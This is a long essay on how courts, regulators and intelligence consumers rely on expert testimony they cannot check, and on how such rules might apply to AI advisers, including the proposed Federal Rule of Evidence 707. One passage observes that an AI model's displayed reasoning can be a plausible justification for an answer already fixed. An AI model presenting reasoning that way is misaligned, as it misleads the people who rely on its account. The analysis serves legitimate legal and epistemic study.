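# How Institutions Act on Expert Testimony They Cannot Verify, and What Carries Over to AI Advisers

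## The problem of acting on advice one cannot check

Expert testimony is a claim that someone makes based on knowledge the hearer lacks. Courts, regulators and governments act on it daily, but the decision-maker (the judge, juror, official or policymaker who has to act) usually cannot verify it, meaning establish that it is true by their own checks, without taking the expert's word. Plato raised the problem in the *Charmides*, where Socrates wonders whether a man can tell a real doctor from someone who pretends to be one. Legal systems, drug agencies and intelligence services have each built procedures to deal with it, and it has now come up again with AI advisers, which are AI systems whose claims or recommendations a person or institution uses to make decisions.

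A group of lawsuits in North Carolina shows how judges face this problem. Between 1953 and 1987 toxic chemicals contaminated the drinking water at Camp Lejeune, a Marine Corps base where nearly a million people lived or worked, and a 2022 law allows those who later fell ill to claim compensation. The government hired Julie Goodman, of the consulting firm Gradient, to review the science. She concluded that there was too little evidence to link the water to kidney cancer or Parkinson's disease, which contradicted the findings of the government's own Department of Veterans Affairs. In March 2026 a magistrate judge struck her reports from the record because she had submitted nearly 300 changes as "corrections" and the court's rules allow only minor ones (WUNC, *Judge tosses reports by DoJ expert witness*, 2026). He could rule on that without knowing any toxicology, and his order did not settle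 whether the water was linked to the diseases. In November government lawyers were still contesting the link to kidney cancer, while Frank Bove, a retired federal scientist, disputed their reading of the research (Weston, *Federal scientist challenges Justice Department's kidney cancer defense in Camp Lejeune litigation*, 2026).

To decide for themselves, the judges would have to know how much of each chemical was in the pipes in, say, 1977, whether such doses can cause kidney cancer, and whether they caused it in this plaintiff. Nobody can go back and sample the water. The other two questions depend on research that the two sides interpret differently and that takes years of training to read well. A judge has to rule even when a scientist could wait for better data. One assessment of the science may also affect more than one case here. Weston (2026) reported in *Camp Lejeune litigation gains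 momentum as judge allows evidence from first trial* that a judge let the scientific evidence from the first trial carry over into a second while the first ruling was still pending.

An institution can err by acting on a false claim (false acceptance) or by refusing to act on a true one (false rejection). In this case, the first means paying people whose illness had some other cause, and the second means turning away people whom the water did make ill. If the claim has probability *p* of being true, a false acceptance does harm *a* and a false rejection does harm *r*, then accepting has an expected harm of (1 − *p*)*a* and rejecting has an expected harm of *pr*. Accepting is therefore the better bet when *p* is greater than *a*/(*a* + *r*). If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is one half, which is roughly where Congress set it for Camp Lejeune. The Department of Justice describes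 the law as covering diseases "at least 'as likely as not'" caused by the exposure. An official who thinks approving a dangerous drug is nine times worse than refusing a good one should require a 90% probability that the drug is good.

The stakes on each side are open to argument. During one of the November trials, government lawyers cited $330 trillion in claims, and advocates for the victims disputed the arithmetic (Weston 2026, *DOJ cites $330 trillion in Camp Lejeune claims*). But even when *a* and *r* are agreed, the formula does not give *p*, which the judge needs the experts for.

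People can also doubt either that an expert knows the answer or that she is telling them what she knows. Mike Partain, who has long campaigned for the Camp Lejeune victims, raised both doubts about Goodman when he complained to WUNC that nobody else had peer-reviewed her work and that the government was paying for its preferred conclusion. Such complaints are worth keeping apart, since a paid expert may be right and a disinterested one may lack the relevant knowledge. Guerrero's *Living with Ignorance in a World of Experts* distinguishes four questions a non-expert may need to answer: whether this person is an expert in the field, whether she is more of one than her rival, whether she believes her testimony is the truest thing she can say, and whether this particular piece of testimony is likely to be accurate. A diploma helps answer the first question but is hardly any evidence of her sincerity.

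Guerrero complains that other philosophers have modelled testimony on a stranger giving directions, who has no reason to mislead anyone. Doctors, manufacturers, politicians and grant-seeking scientists often have some interest in what the hearer believes, and Guerrero cites the experts whom the tobacco and beryllium industries enlisted in their defence. Experts are more likely to know the truth, but their expertise also makes it harder for the hearer to notice when a claim is implausible, or to confirm it with anyone except another expert.

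### Why dependence can be rational

Hardwig (1985) argued in *Epistemic Dependence* that it is usually bad advice to tell someone in this position to read up on the subject. He imagines an expert, A, who has evidence for some proposition *p*, and a layman, B, who has none. But B has good reasons to believe that A has good reasons to believe *p*; he knows, for instance, that A has carried out the inquiry that the question calls for. Hardwig thinks B then has good reasons to believe *p* too, even if B could never carry out the inquiry himself, could not judge A's evidence and might not understand it.

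Hardwig admits that B's reasons for trusting A are odd, because they support the view that A knows what she is talking about without strengthening the case for *p* itself. A chain of people who each trust the next has to end with somebody who holds the evidence. Hardwig still calls B rational, because otherwise most of what anybody believes in a complex society would be irrational, and people would become less rational as their society found out more, which he considers absurd. Someone who insisted on thinking everything through alone would end up with crude, uninformed and untested beliefs, and someone who checks one expert by asking others only makes the chain longer.

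Scientists depend on each other in the same way. Hardwig's example is a 1983 particle physics paper with 99 authors. The collaboration spent about 50 person-years on equipment and perhaps another 50 on collecting data, then searched more than two million pictures to find 47 events of the kind it was studying. Many of the authors would not have known how a given number in the paper was obtained.

Matheson, in *Why think for yourself*, accepts that thinking for oneself is almost never the best available way to reach the right answer, and asks why anyone should then value it. Willard (1990), in *Authority*, applied Hardwig's argument to public officials, who in his view cannot escape dependence on experts and cannot reasonably master every field they deal with. He argued that acquiescing to authorities is presumptively rational but cuts off debate, a cost that Hardwig says less about.

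Hardwig does allow a layman to refuse to defer to an expert. The layman may have grounds to think that the expert has a stake in the outcome, is lying, or is covering for colleagues. Such charges matter more when they come from a layman, because a fellow expert can test the argument directly and will discover the bias that way. Hardwig also admits that his account fails when experts disagree. He says the layman should then suspend belief or, if that is impossible, form a belief on some "admittedly nonrational basis". This is a large concession, because trials normally have opposing experts, and a judge who suspends belief about Camp Lejeune still has to find for one side.

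### What a novice has to go on

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked whether a novice can, while still a novice, have good grounds for trusting one of two rival experts more than the other, a question Hardwig had left open. Goldman thought Hardwig had been too quick to call the layman's trust "blind", because a novice who lacks the experts' reasons may still have grounds for thinking that one expert's reasons are better. He listed five possible sources of such grounds and found a problem with each.

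- The arguments that the experts give. A novice can seldom judge the premises, but may notice that one expert has an answer to every objection while the other has none. A well-coached witness can produce the same impression, and Guerrero adds that a good coach would train her to reply with confidence even when she has no reply.
- The agreement of other experts. Numbers count for little if the others are merely repeating someone.
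- Credentials, and the opinions of people who assess experts. These come from other members of the same field, so they are worth no more than the field is. Goldman mentions Robyn Dawes's attack on the mental health profession, which has plenty of credentials and, if Dawes is right, doubtful expertise.
- Interests and biases. In one comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs, 38% of those that nonprofit organisations had paid for reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those with drug-company money. (Companies may also prefer to fund studies they expect to go well, so the gap is not a pure measure of distortion.) Often both experts have an interest, and a bias that a whole discipline shares is very hard to see from outside.
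- Track records, or how often each expert has been right on past questions whose answers are now known. Goldman thought this might be the novice's best evidence. A juror, though, cannot leave the courtroom to look up the witnesses' past results.

Track records also raise a deeper puzzle, because marking an expert's past answers seems to require the expertise one lacks. Goldman's solution is that a novice may be unable to check a claim at one time but able to check it at another. He calls the claim esoteric when the novice cannot check it and exoteric when they can. In 2000 an ordinary person could not tell whether there would be an eclipse of the sun over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130. On that day, anyone there will be able to look up and see. Someone who repeatedly gets such predictions right must have some way of knowing that the rest of us lack, and we can conclude this without learning any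 astronomy.

Repairs work the same way. The owner of a broken air conditioner cannot say what will fix it, but can tell whether it runs after the repair. Repeated success is unlikely to be luck when there are thousands of possible answers, as when a doctor picks one medicine from all those on the market. Once novices have established that a few people are experts, they have some reason to trust the people those experts train or vouch for.

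A novice can check a predicted eclipse when the date arrives, but may never be able to check a claim that the water at Camp Lejeune gave a particular man cancer. The novice could score a toxicologist on the claims that can be checked and trust her on the rest, but that assumes her skill carries over from one kind of claim to the other, which a novice cannot check either.

### Courts, regulators and intelligence consumers

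In an American civil trial, the parties choose and pay the experts. A judge first decides whether each expert's evidence is reliable enough for the court to hear. Three of the four judges handling the Camp Lejeune cases have held that the 2022 law does not relax this gatekeeping (Mealey's, *Camp Lejeune Orders Set Standards For Experts, Allow Some Offset Of Damages*, 2026). A jury or a judge then decides who is right. The Camp Lejeune plaintiffs wanted juries because they expected them to be more generous, but the court refused (Roll Call, *Jury trials denied in Camp Lejeune lawsuits*, 2024). Courts rarely learn whether they were right. A higher court may reverse a ruling, but it works from the same record, and most disputes about what made someone ill have no equivalent of the DNA tests that have cleared some convicted prisoners.

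A drug regulator hears mainly from the sponsor, the company that seeks approval for a product and supplies the studies on it. The officials who decide are often scientists, so they are better able than a juror to judge the evidence, but they did not run the trials. If they approve a harmful drug, they may learn of the mistake from injuries among patients, but they get no such evidence when they refuse a good drug, because patients do not receive it.

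Presidents, ministers and generals read assessments by analysts who frequently cannot tell them where the information came from. Later events often do test these assessments, sometimes within weeks, but the results can be hard to interpret. A government that takes a warning seriously may deter the attack, and the warning then looks much like a false alarm.

### Where an AI adviser fits

To the person receiving advice, an AI adviser looks like another expert. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) argues that some systems already qualify as "artificial epistemic authorities", meaning that they are more reliable than their users in some domain and that users cannot follow how they reach their answers. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt, 2026) points out that AI output reads like fluent, apparently confident testimony, and that people tend to treat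 fluency as a sign of credibility, whether or not the answer is supported.

Such a system may not be an expert. Grundmann, in a later paper also called *Experts*, describes a man named Max who knows no advanced mathematics but can get the right answer to any mathematical question by asking a friend who is a world-famous mathematician. Grundmann denies that Max is an expert, since he cannot do the mathematics on his own. One could say something similar of a system that only passes on what it found in its training data. The distinction matters little to a decision-maker in an office or a courtroom, who needs the answers to be right, as Max's nearly always are.

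The doubt about competence applies to AI with little change, but the doubt about honesty has to be reworded. Karnatak and colleagues do not attribute beliefs or intentions to these systems, and ask whether their outputs function like those of a trustworthy source. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) observes that current systems pursue accuracy largely because training rewards it, and that the reasoning they display can be a plausible justification for an answer that was already fixed. The doubt about honesty then becomes a doubt about whether an output is the best estimate the system could have given or something else that training happened to reward.

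The larger differences are in the institutions and incentives around the adviser. Marchal and colleagues note that human experts owe much of their credibility to peer review, careers that reward truthfulness and penalties for dishonesty. An AI adviser has no career and swears no oath. Lange counts its freedom from social and economic pressure as a possible advantage, and it may be one, though the company that trains and sells the system faces plenty of both. He is more concerned that these systems do not show the hesitation or self-doubt that sometimes reveals when a human witness is struggling.

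One AI model can advise thousands of offices at once, so a flaw that would affect a handful of cases in a human expert's career can affect all of those offices. A second opinion may also come from the same model under another name. Developers replace their models within months, and one version's track record may be a poor guide to the next. Marchal and colleagues propose that AI agents carry verifiable credentials, mainly to establish whose agent it is and what it has permission to do. These credentials would also state the model's version, so they could at least show a user which version is answering. However, an institution can test an AI adviser more extensively than a human expert would tolerate. Before relying on it, the institution can put ten thousand questions with known answers to it, and ask the same question fifty times in different words.

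There are roughly six views on how to act on testimony under these conditions. The first is to screen the expert's method, as American federal judges have had to do since the Supreme Court's *Daubert* decision of 1993. The second, which trial lawyers trust more, is to have an opponent challenge the testimony. Lawyers do this through cross-examination, in which the other side questions a witness to expose weak points. The AI counterpart is debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers before a less capable judge. The third, used by regulators, is to make the source prove its case. The fourth, favored by reformers of intelligence analysis, is to grade sources and track their accuracy. The fifth, which is closest to Hardwig's view, is to defer to whoever is better informed. The sixth and most cautious is to act only on what one can check.

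Much of their disagreement comes down to three questions, and experiments with AI advisers now bear on all of them. The first is whether non-experts can tell a reliable adviser from a persuasive one. If they cannot, setting two advisers against each other may only reward the more persuasive one. The second is whether agreement between AI advisers counts as corroboration, the support that one source gives another when their errors are independent. The third is whether track records and penalties work on a source that has no reputation to protect and may no longer be in use next year.

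## Screening the expert's method: court admissibility rules

A judge in the Camp Lejeune cases cannot tell whether a solvent in the tap water causes kidney cancer, but she can ask an epidemiologist who says it does whether anyone has tested his method, how often it gives wrong answers, and whether he applied it properly in this case. Similarly, a nurse can rely on a thermometer without knowing how it works if somebody has checked it against a more accurate one and she has put it in the right place.

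Error rates are especially useful because they bear on *p*, the probability that the claim is true. Suppose a laboratory technique reports a match in 90% of cases where two samples share a source, and in 1% of cases where they do not. A reported match then multiplies the odds of a common source by 90. If the other evidence put those odds at 1 to 100, they rise to 90 to 100, a probability of about 47%. With a false-match rate of 0.1%, the same report would raise the probability to 90%. A juror who knows no chemistry can follow this calculation, and a study of the technique could supply the false-match rate.

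Gatekeeping also comes before the trial. A charming witness with a worthless technique never gets to charm the jury.

### From Frye to the 2023 amendment

American courts at first relied on other scientists to judge an expert's method. In *Frye v. United States* (1923), a man accused of murder wanted an expert to testify that he had passed an early lie-detector test, which measured systolic blood pressure. The appeals court upheld the trial judge's refusal because the test had not yet gained "general acceptance in the particular field in which it belongs". A judge can apply that standard without learning any physiology. But the standard keeps out sound new techniques, and it lets in unsound ones if the "field" consists of the people who make a living from them. California, New York and Illinois still use versions of the standard.

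The Supreme Court replaced *Frye* in the federal courts with *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993). Two boys were born with malformed limbs, and their families blamed Bendectin, an anti-nausea drug their mothers had taken. The company's expert had reviewed more than 30 studies covering over 130,000 patients, and said that none had found the drug to cause malformations. The families' eight experts relied on animal and test-tube experiments, the drug's chemical structure, and an unpublished reanalysis of the human studies. The lower courts excluded this testimony under *Frye*. The Supreme Court held that the Federal Rules of Evidence, which Congress enacted in 1975, had displaced *Frye*, and that the judge must make sure that expert testimony is relevant and rests on a reliable foundation.

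The opinion suggested that judges consider whether the theory can be and has been tested, whether it has been peer reviewed and published, its known or potential error rate, whether standards control the technique's use, and whether the field generally accepts it. Judges were to assess the method, not the conclusion. Chief Justice Rehnquist, who dissented in part, said he did not know what it meant for a theory's scientific status to depend on its "falsifiability", and suspected that some federal judges would not know either. When the case returned to the appeals court, the court again excluded the families' experts.

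The Supreme Court weakened the distinction between method and conclusion four years later, in *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997). Robert Joiner, an electrician who smoked, had developed lung cancer after working with fluids that contained PCBs, a class of industrial chemicals. His experts relied partly on studies in which infant mice developed tumours after researchers injected them with massive doses of PCBs. The Court said that methods and conclusions "are not entirely distinct from one another" and that a judge may exclude an opinion when the gap between it and the data is too great. It also told appeals courts to overturn such rulings only for abuse of discretion, so two judges can reach opposite results on the same science and both rulings can be upheld.

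*Joiner* made the screen more sensible but harder to defend as a test of method alone. An expert can always describe what he did as a respectable method, such as reviewing the literature, so a judge who never looks at the step from data to conclusion will exclude almost nobody. But a judge who decides that mouse studies don't adequately support a conclusion about Joiner is making a scientific judgement. Justice Stevens, dissenting in part, pointed out that the Environmental Protection Agency also assesses risks by weighing all the studies together, as Joiner's experts had.

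*Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999) extended the judge's duty from scientists to every kind of expert, including engineers and people who testify from experience. It also let judges set aside the *Daubert* factors where they do not fit. The judge must still make sure that an expert is as rigorous in court as experts in the same field are in their ordinary work.

Many judges went on admitting doubtful experts, reasoning that any weakness affected only the weight of the evidence, which the jury decides. A speaker in *Conference on Proposed Amendments* (2019) said that such challenges all "go off to the jury". The 2023 amendment to Rule 702, the federal rule on expert witnesses, responded to this practice. The party offering the expert must now show the judge that, more likely than not, the testimony will help the jury, rests on sufficient facts and comes from reliable methods, and that the expert's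 opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case. Most of this was already the law. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the federal rules, explains that the amendment put the standard of proof into the text because so many courts had overlooked it.

### How an admissibility hearing works

*Kumho Tire* shows how much a judge can do without technical knowledge. In July 1993 a tyre on the Carmichael family's minivan blew out, and one passenger died in the crash. The family sued the tyre's manufacturer, and their expert, Dennis Carlson, said a defect had caused the blowout.

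In a case like this, the expert first writes a report that sets out his opinions, the data behind them, his qualifications and his fee. The other side's lawyers question him under oath before trial, then ask the judge to exclude him. The judge may decide from the written arguments alone or hold a hearing with witnesses. Either way, she may consider material that the jury could not see.

She begins with the witness's qualifications. Carlson had a master's degree in mechanical engineering and ten years at Michelin, and nobody seriously questioned his expertise. Next she asks whether the testimony would help settle the dispute, which it would, since the family's case depended on a defect.

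The facts he relied on were less impressive. Carlson had formed his first opinion from photographs and inspected the tyre only on the morning of his deposition. The tyre was old, with badly repaired punctures and parts of its tread worn bald. He could not say whether it had travelled more than 10,000 miles, or more than 50,000.

Carlson reasoned that tread separates from a tyre either because of a defect or because the owner has run it underinflated or overloaded. He looked for four physical signs of such misuse, and if he did not find at least two, he concluded that there was a defect. The Supreme Court found no indication that other experts in the industry used this two-out-of-four test, and no articles that supported it.

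The tyre showed all four signs to some extent, but Carlson, relying only on sight and touch, had dismissed each as too slight to count. The Court accepted that an expert can learn a good deal from looking at and touching a tyre, but doubted that anyone could draw so fine a distinction that way.

The trial judge had excluded Carlson's testimony and, since the family had no other evidence of a defect, had given judgment for the manufacturer without a trial. The Supreme Court approved. If the judge had admitted the testimony, the jury would have heard Carlson and the manufacturer's lawyers would have cross-examined him. The admissibility hearing often decides the case when a claimant has only one expert.

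The judge did not need to know what makes tyres fail. The weaknesses were mismatches between how Carlson described his test and how he used it, and an attentive outsider could see them. The screen probably works best in cases like this. It is less clear how it would deal with a method that everyone in a field applies consistently but that does not work.

### What the screen let through

Forensic science provided such methods. For decades, examiners had compared fingerprints, bullets, hairs and bite marks, and told juries that a mark came from a particular person or gun. They had training, professional societies, manuals and long experience, and courts had admitted their testimony since well before *Daubert*.

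In 2009 the National Research Council, which advised the US government on science, published *Strengthening Forensic Science in the United States*. It concluded that no forensic method except DNA analysis had been rigorously shown to link evidence to a specific individual or source consistently and with a high degree of certainty. In 2016 the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology reviewed methods that rely on comparing features in *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts*. It asked for studies in which examiners judge many samples whose true source the researchers know. It accepted fingerprint comparison by that standard, although the error rates were probably higher than jurors would expect. It found that firearms comparison did not meet the standard because only one suitably designed study existed, and it saw little prospect of validating bite-mark comparison.

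Judges had been supposed to ask these questions since *Daubert*, 16 years before the first review and 23 before the second. Michael Risinger's survey of rulings, *Navigating Expert Reliability* (2000), suggests one reason they did not. Companies that challenged a plaintiff's expert usually won, while criminal defendants who challenged the prosecution's expert almost always lost. A company can pay for its own scientists and a long hearing, and most criminal defendants cannot. Judges also found it easier to cite the many earlier decisions admitting the same kind of evidence than to reopen the question.

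In 2015 the FBI reported on its review of old trials in which its examiners' testimony on microscopic hair comparison had helped the prosecution. In 257 of the first 268 trials reviewed, the testimony contained scientifically invalid statements. That figure counts overstated testimony, and many of the defendants may have been guilty. But a judge who asked for the error rate of hair comparison would have found that nobody could give one.

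Better estimates of error rates now exist for some methods. In *Accuracy and Reliability of Forensic Latent Fingerprint Decisions*, Ulery and colleagues (2011) gave 169 examiners about 100 pairs of prints each. The examiners wrongly declared a match in 0.1% of comparisons of prints from different people, and wrongly excluded a match in 7.5% of comparisons of prints from the same person. Five examiners made all the false matches, whereas 85% of the examiners made at least one false exclusion.

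The firearms study that the President's Council accepted is harder to interpret because its error rate depends on how inconclusive answers are counted. Baldwin and colleagues at the Ames Laboratory gave 218 examiners a total of 2,178 comparisons in which the cartridge cases came from different guns. The examiners correctly ruled out a match 1,421 times, wrongly declared one 22 times and called the other 735 inconclusive. Dividing the 22 by all the comparisons gives an error rate of 1.0%. Leaving out the inconclusive answers, as the Council did, gives 1.5%. Counting them as errors, on the view that examiners should have been able to exclude those guns, gives 35%. An examiner could cut the first two rates to zero by calling every hard case inconclusive. That might be a good policy in casework, but a court could learn little about her skill from the resulting rate.

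The volunteers in both studies knew they were being tested, and no detective had told them that the suspect had confessed. The results are averages over many people and samples of varying difficulty, so they do not give the error rate of the particular examiner who is testifying, or the error rate for a smudged partial print. They do show that trained examiners can do far better than chance, and they refute the old claim that the method never errs. Before these studies, a judge had only the examiners' word on how accurate the method was.

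### Whether judges can do the screening

Scott Brewer argued in *Scientific Expert Testimony and Intellectual Due Process* (1998) that no amount of diligence would cure the problem. He thought courts owe the people affected by their decisions reasoning that is not arbitrary, as well as fair procedure. He asked how a judge or juror who is not a scientist could have a good reason for choosing between two qualified scientists who contradict each other.

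Brewer considered four ways a non-expert could choose between competing experts. She can assess the science directly, but that requires the competence she lacks. She can apply general standards of reasoning and look for contradictions or unsupported leaps, but in a serious scientific dispute both sides will usually pass, and telling a real contradiction from an apparent one may take expertise. She can watch the witnesses' demeanour, but lawyers coach and pay for that. Or she can compare credentials, but both sides can hire professors, and she would need to know the field to know which appointments and prizes indicate real expertise. If none of these gives her a good reason, her choice is arbitrary even when it happens to be right. Brewer concluded that whoever has the legal authority to decide also needs the scientific training to understand the dispute.

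The argument applies to the judge who screens testimony as well as to the jury, because experts also disagree about methods. If one toxicologist says that a rat study is a sound basis for a conclusion about people and another says it is not, a judge who accepts either view is choosing between experts.

*Asking the Gatekeepers* (Gatowski et al., 2001) surveyed 400 state trial judges, sampled to represent the country, with a 71% response rate for the main telephone interview. Judges strongly supported the gatekeeping role, whichever standard their own state used. When asked to explain how they would apply each *Daubert* factor, only 5% showed a clear understanding of falsifiability and only 4% of error rate. Judges did much better on peer review and general acceptance, and gave general acceptance the most weight. Many judges under *Daubert* may therefore have been applying something close to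 *Frye*.

The survey is 25 years old, and it tested whether judges could explain concepts over the telephone. A judge who cannot define falsifiability might still see what was wrong with Carlson's tyre test, so an experiment on decisions is more informative. Chorn and Kovera (2019) ran one, published in *Law and Human Behavior*, with 111 judges, 95 attorneys and 192 mock jurors. They varied the reliability (whether a measure gives consistent results) and validity (whether it measures what it is supposed to) of an expert's psychological evidence. The variations did not influence any group's decisions.

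A study with 111 judges could miss a small effect. An experiment also doesn't reproduce a real challenge, in which the opposing party has months to find the flaw and a strong incentive to explain it simply. But then the judge's performance depends on how good the opposing party is, which fits Risinger's finding about who wins.

Defenders of the screen have evidence that it had an effect. The Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts, asked federal judges about their most recent civil trial with expert witnesses. In 1991, 25% had excluded or limited some of the expert evidence, and in 1998, after *Daubert*, 41% had. Dixon and Gill (2001), in a RAND study of 399 federal opinions, found that the share of challenged evidence that judges rejected rose after *Daubert* and then fell after 1997. They suggested that lawyers had learned to bring better experts or to stop offering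 weak ones. If so, much of the screen's effect would not show up in court opinions. But Cheng and Yoon (2005), in *Does Frye or Daubert Matter?*, looked at how often defendants moved lawsuits from state to federal court. They found no sign that defendants in *Frye* states were keener to move, as they should have been if *Daubert* were stricter.

These figures don't show whether judges excluded the right experts. A higher exclusion rate could mean that judges admitted fewer unreliable experts, excluded more reliable ones, or both.

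A better reply to Brewer is that his standard is too demanding. Goldman's novice has several weak clues, and a decision based on them is uncertain but not arbitrary. A judge who can spot the worst methods in, say, three cases out of five does better than a coin toss, and the court has to decide the case anyway. She can also get help. In 1996, a federal judge in the silicone breast implant litigation appointed a panel of four independent scientists, which reported two years later that the evidence did not show that implants caused the diseases in question. The judge still had to take the panel's word, so this is a form of deference, as are proposals to have jurors ask what most experts in the field believe.

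The forensic record also leaves room to defend the screen. The two reviews reached their conclusions by examining testing and error rates, so the screen's questions about these were sound, but courts had failed to insist on answers. The same record suggests, however, that a body of scientists with a year to spend should ask the questions instead of a busy judge.

### Extending the screen to AI: proposed Rule 707

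The federal rules already cover an expert who uses AI, because she has to show that her tools are reliable. The difficulty arises when no expert testifies. In an abstract on Legal Theory Blog (*Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*, 2026), Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, gives the example of a police officer who testifies that ChatGPT concluded that the defendant did it, which no rule squarely prevents. The officer is an ordinary witness who reports what he read on a screen. If a human analyst had reached the same conclusion, the court would have screened it as expert opinion.

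The Advisory Committee proposed to close this gap with a new Rule 707. Under the first version, "machine-generated" evidence that would count as expert testimony if a person gave it would have to meet the reliability requirements of Rule 702, even if no expert testified. UIC Law Library's *Proposed New FRE 707* records that the committee voted eight to one to release the proposal for public comment, without meaning to endorse it. The comment period ran from August 2025 to February 2026.

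Of the 59 written comments that arrived by the deadline, only three supported the draft without qualification, while 27 requested changes and 27 opposed it. The American College of Trial Lawyers endorsed the rule, arguing that AI output often functions like expert testimony. According to Lexvisio (2026), the American Bar Association thought the rule redundant. Many people disliked the word "machine". The Washington Legal Foundation noted that a computer printout is literally machine-generated evidence (WLF, 2026).

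A sharper dispute concerned whether the problem exists yet. At the committee's meeting in May 2026, the Department of Justice said that the problem had not yet appeared in court and that the Department would rather have no Rule 707 at all. Nicole Owens, a federal public defender, replied that defenders were already seeing such evidence. She distinguished software that copies the contents of a phone from an AI tool that uses the copied data to infer who was working with whom. In her view, the copy may not need an expert to vouch for it, but the inference is the kind an expert would make.

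Some critics feared that the rule would encourage parties to offer AI evidence with no human expert. Andrea Roth, a Berkeley law professor who helped develop the rule, answered that "the status quo already allows this", according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. She seems to be right, because a rule that requires proof of reliability is stricter than having no clear rule, even if it doesn't require an expert witness.

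The committee considered three redrafts in May. One would have required an expert to establish that the evidence was reliable enough to admit. Another would also have required an expert to testify at trial, where the other side could cross-examine. Members preferred the third, which refers to "artificial intelligence" instead of machines. It would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, but would let a judge rely on other proof "in exceptional circumstances". The accompanying note gives the example of convincing validation tests and objective studies showing a low error rate. The party offering the evidence would also have to give its opponent reasonable notice, to allow a fair chance to respond. The rule would not apply to facts that a court can accept without proof, and the committee's reporter gave distances on Google Maps as an example.

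The committee held this version for an autumn session with technical experts and litigators instead of sending it out for comment. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) calculated that any form of the rule was by then more than three years from taking effect.

The committee met in Boston on 15 October 2026. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the meeting opened with a panel on deepfakes, the subject of a separate draft rule on authenticity. At the panel, a lawyer from OpenAI said she did not expect there ever to be a scientific method for detecting AI images. Rule 707 remains a draft. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the AI rules project, and Bellin's abstract treats the federal proposal as one that did not survive public comment.

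Bellin would instead extend the hearsay rule to what an AI system "told" a witness. The rule generally stops a witness from repeating what another person said out of court, with many exceptions for statements that are likely to be reliable. The Advisory Committee had thought hearsay a poor fit because the usual remedy is to bring the speaker to court for cross-examination, which is impossible with an AI process. Bellin's proposal would keep the officer's ChatGPT story out unless an exception applied. A judge would still have to decide which systems qualify for an exception, and that would again require looking at testing and error rates.

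### What the Daubert factors would mean for a general-purpose model

One submission to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) complained that Rule 707 would make every reader translate "the vocabulary of human expert witnesses" into the world of models and algorithms. The translation is fairly easy for a breath-alcohol machine, which does one thing. It is harder for a general-purpose model, which may both estimate a car's speed from a video and compare two signatures, because a good result on one task is weak evidence that the model will do the other well.

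Testing would therefore have to be specific to the task. Under the committee's note, a judge should consider whether anyone has validated the process in circumstances sufficiently similar to the case. A suitable test of the officer's claim might use a thousand old case files in which later DNA evidence had settled who committed the crime, with any trace of the answer removed. The tester would give the model the sort of summary the officer typed and count how often it named the wrong person. A high score on a law examination would not be a substitute. The parties would then argue about whether the old cases resemble the new one, and the judge would have to decide the kind of question that divided the Supreme Court in *Joiner*.

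A single error rate for such a model would mean very little, because the rate depends on the task, the wording of the question and what the user has already told the system. An officer who tells the model he suspects the defendant before asking who did it may get a different answer from one who lists five names in random order. Models can also give no answer, which raises the same difficulty as the firearms examiners' 735 inconclusive results. A court would need the rate of false accusations separately from the rate of missed culprits, because it can use only the first to judge how far to trust an accusation.

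Peer review is too slow for models that developers replace within months, so in its note the committee looks instead for evaluation by organisations independent of the developer, and for access to the system for those evaluators and the opposing party. Refusing that access would make a system's output harder to admit, which might persuade some developers to grant access.

Standards for how a method is operated may matter more for AI than for human experts. A party can ask a model the same question 50 times and show the court only the answer it likes. Lawyers already shop for favourable experts, but that takes weeks and costs money. A court could require the party to disclose every run, the exact wording of the question, and the model's version and settings. The committee's note mentions a review of what records the system keeps, what it deletes and whether anyone can reproduce the output.

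The general acceptance test depends on whose acceptance counts. Millions of people may use a model for advice without knowing how often it is wrong. Computer scientists may accept that its training method works in general but have no view on whether it can identify a burglar. The relevant field would be people who have tested models on the task in question, and for many tasks no such group exists yet. *Frye*'s old problem could also return if only a system's sellers have tested it.

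The redraft would ordinarily require an expert to explain the system. An engineer can describe what data a model learned from and what its training rewarded, but usually cannot say why it gave a particular answer. The committee recognises in its note that sometimes nobody can, and says that the judge should then in most cases find the method unproven. A party could overcome this problem by having an expert show how the system was trained and, for example through validation studies, that its error rate is low, so the expert may end up presenting test results instead of explaining the system.

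There is a respectable precedent for accepting those results. Fingerprint examiners cannot fully explain their judgements either, and the President's Council accepted their method because studies had measured how often they were wrong. It would be odd to admit an examiner on those grounds and to exclude a model that had done better on the same prints. Validation tests can reasonably replace an explanation when the task is narrow, the testers know the true answers and the developer does not know the questions in advance. (How many tests this takes is a further matter.)

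An explanation can, however, reveal that a model passed its tests for the wrong reason. Zech and colleagues (2018) trained a model to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from different hospital systems. The model could also identify almost perfectly which hospital system an X-ray came from, and this helped it predict pneumonia because the disease was much more common in some systems than in others. It did worse on X-rays from a hospital that had not supplied any training images. Tests on more images from the original hospitals would have missed the fault, but someone could have found it by examining what the model was responding to or by testing it elsewhere. A court that relies on validation alone therefore needs tests that differ from the training data in the ways the real case might, and it has to trust someone to know what those ways are.

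An expert also gives the other side a person to question. Lawyers for Civil Justice, a group that speaks for corporate defendants, asked in its *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* whether anyone can meaningfully test AI evidence at trial once it has passed the screen, if no sponsoring expert is there to cross-examine. The redraft's note raises the same concern. It suggests that judges warn jurors not to assume that output is reliable because a machine produced it, and that opponents might attack the output by showing that the system has contradicted itself. To do that, they would need to put the question to the same version again, which the developer may have withdrawn by the time of the trial.

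## Setting experts against each other: cross-examination and AI debate

Rule 707's drafters worried about losing cross-examination because American courts rely on it to expose weak testimony that passes the admissibility screen. In *Daubert*, the Supreme Court named "vigorous cross-examination" and contrary evidence as the traditional ways to attack expert testimony that is shaky but admissible.

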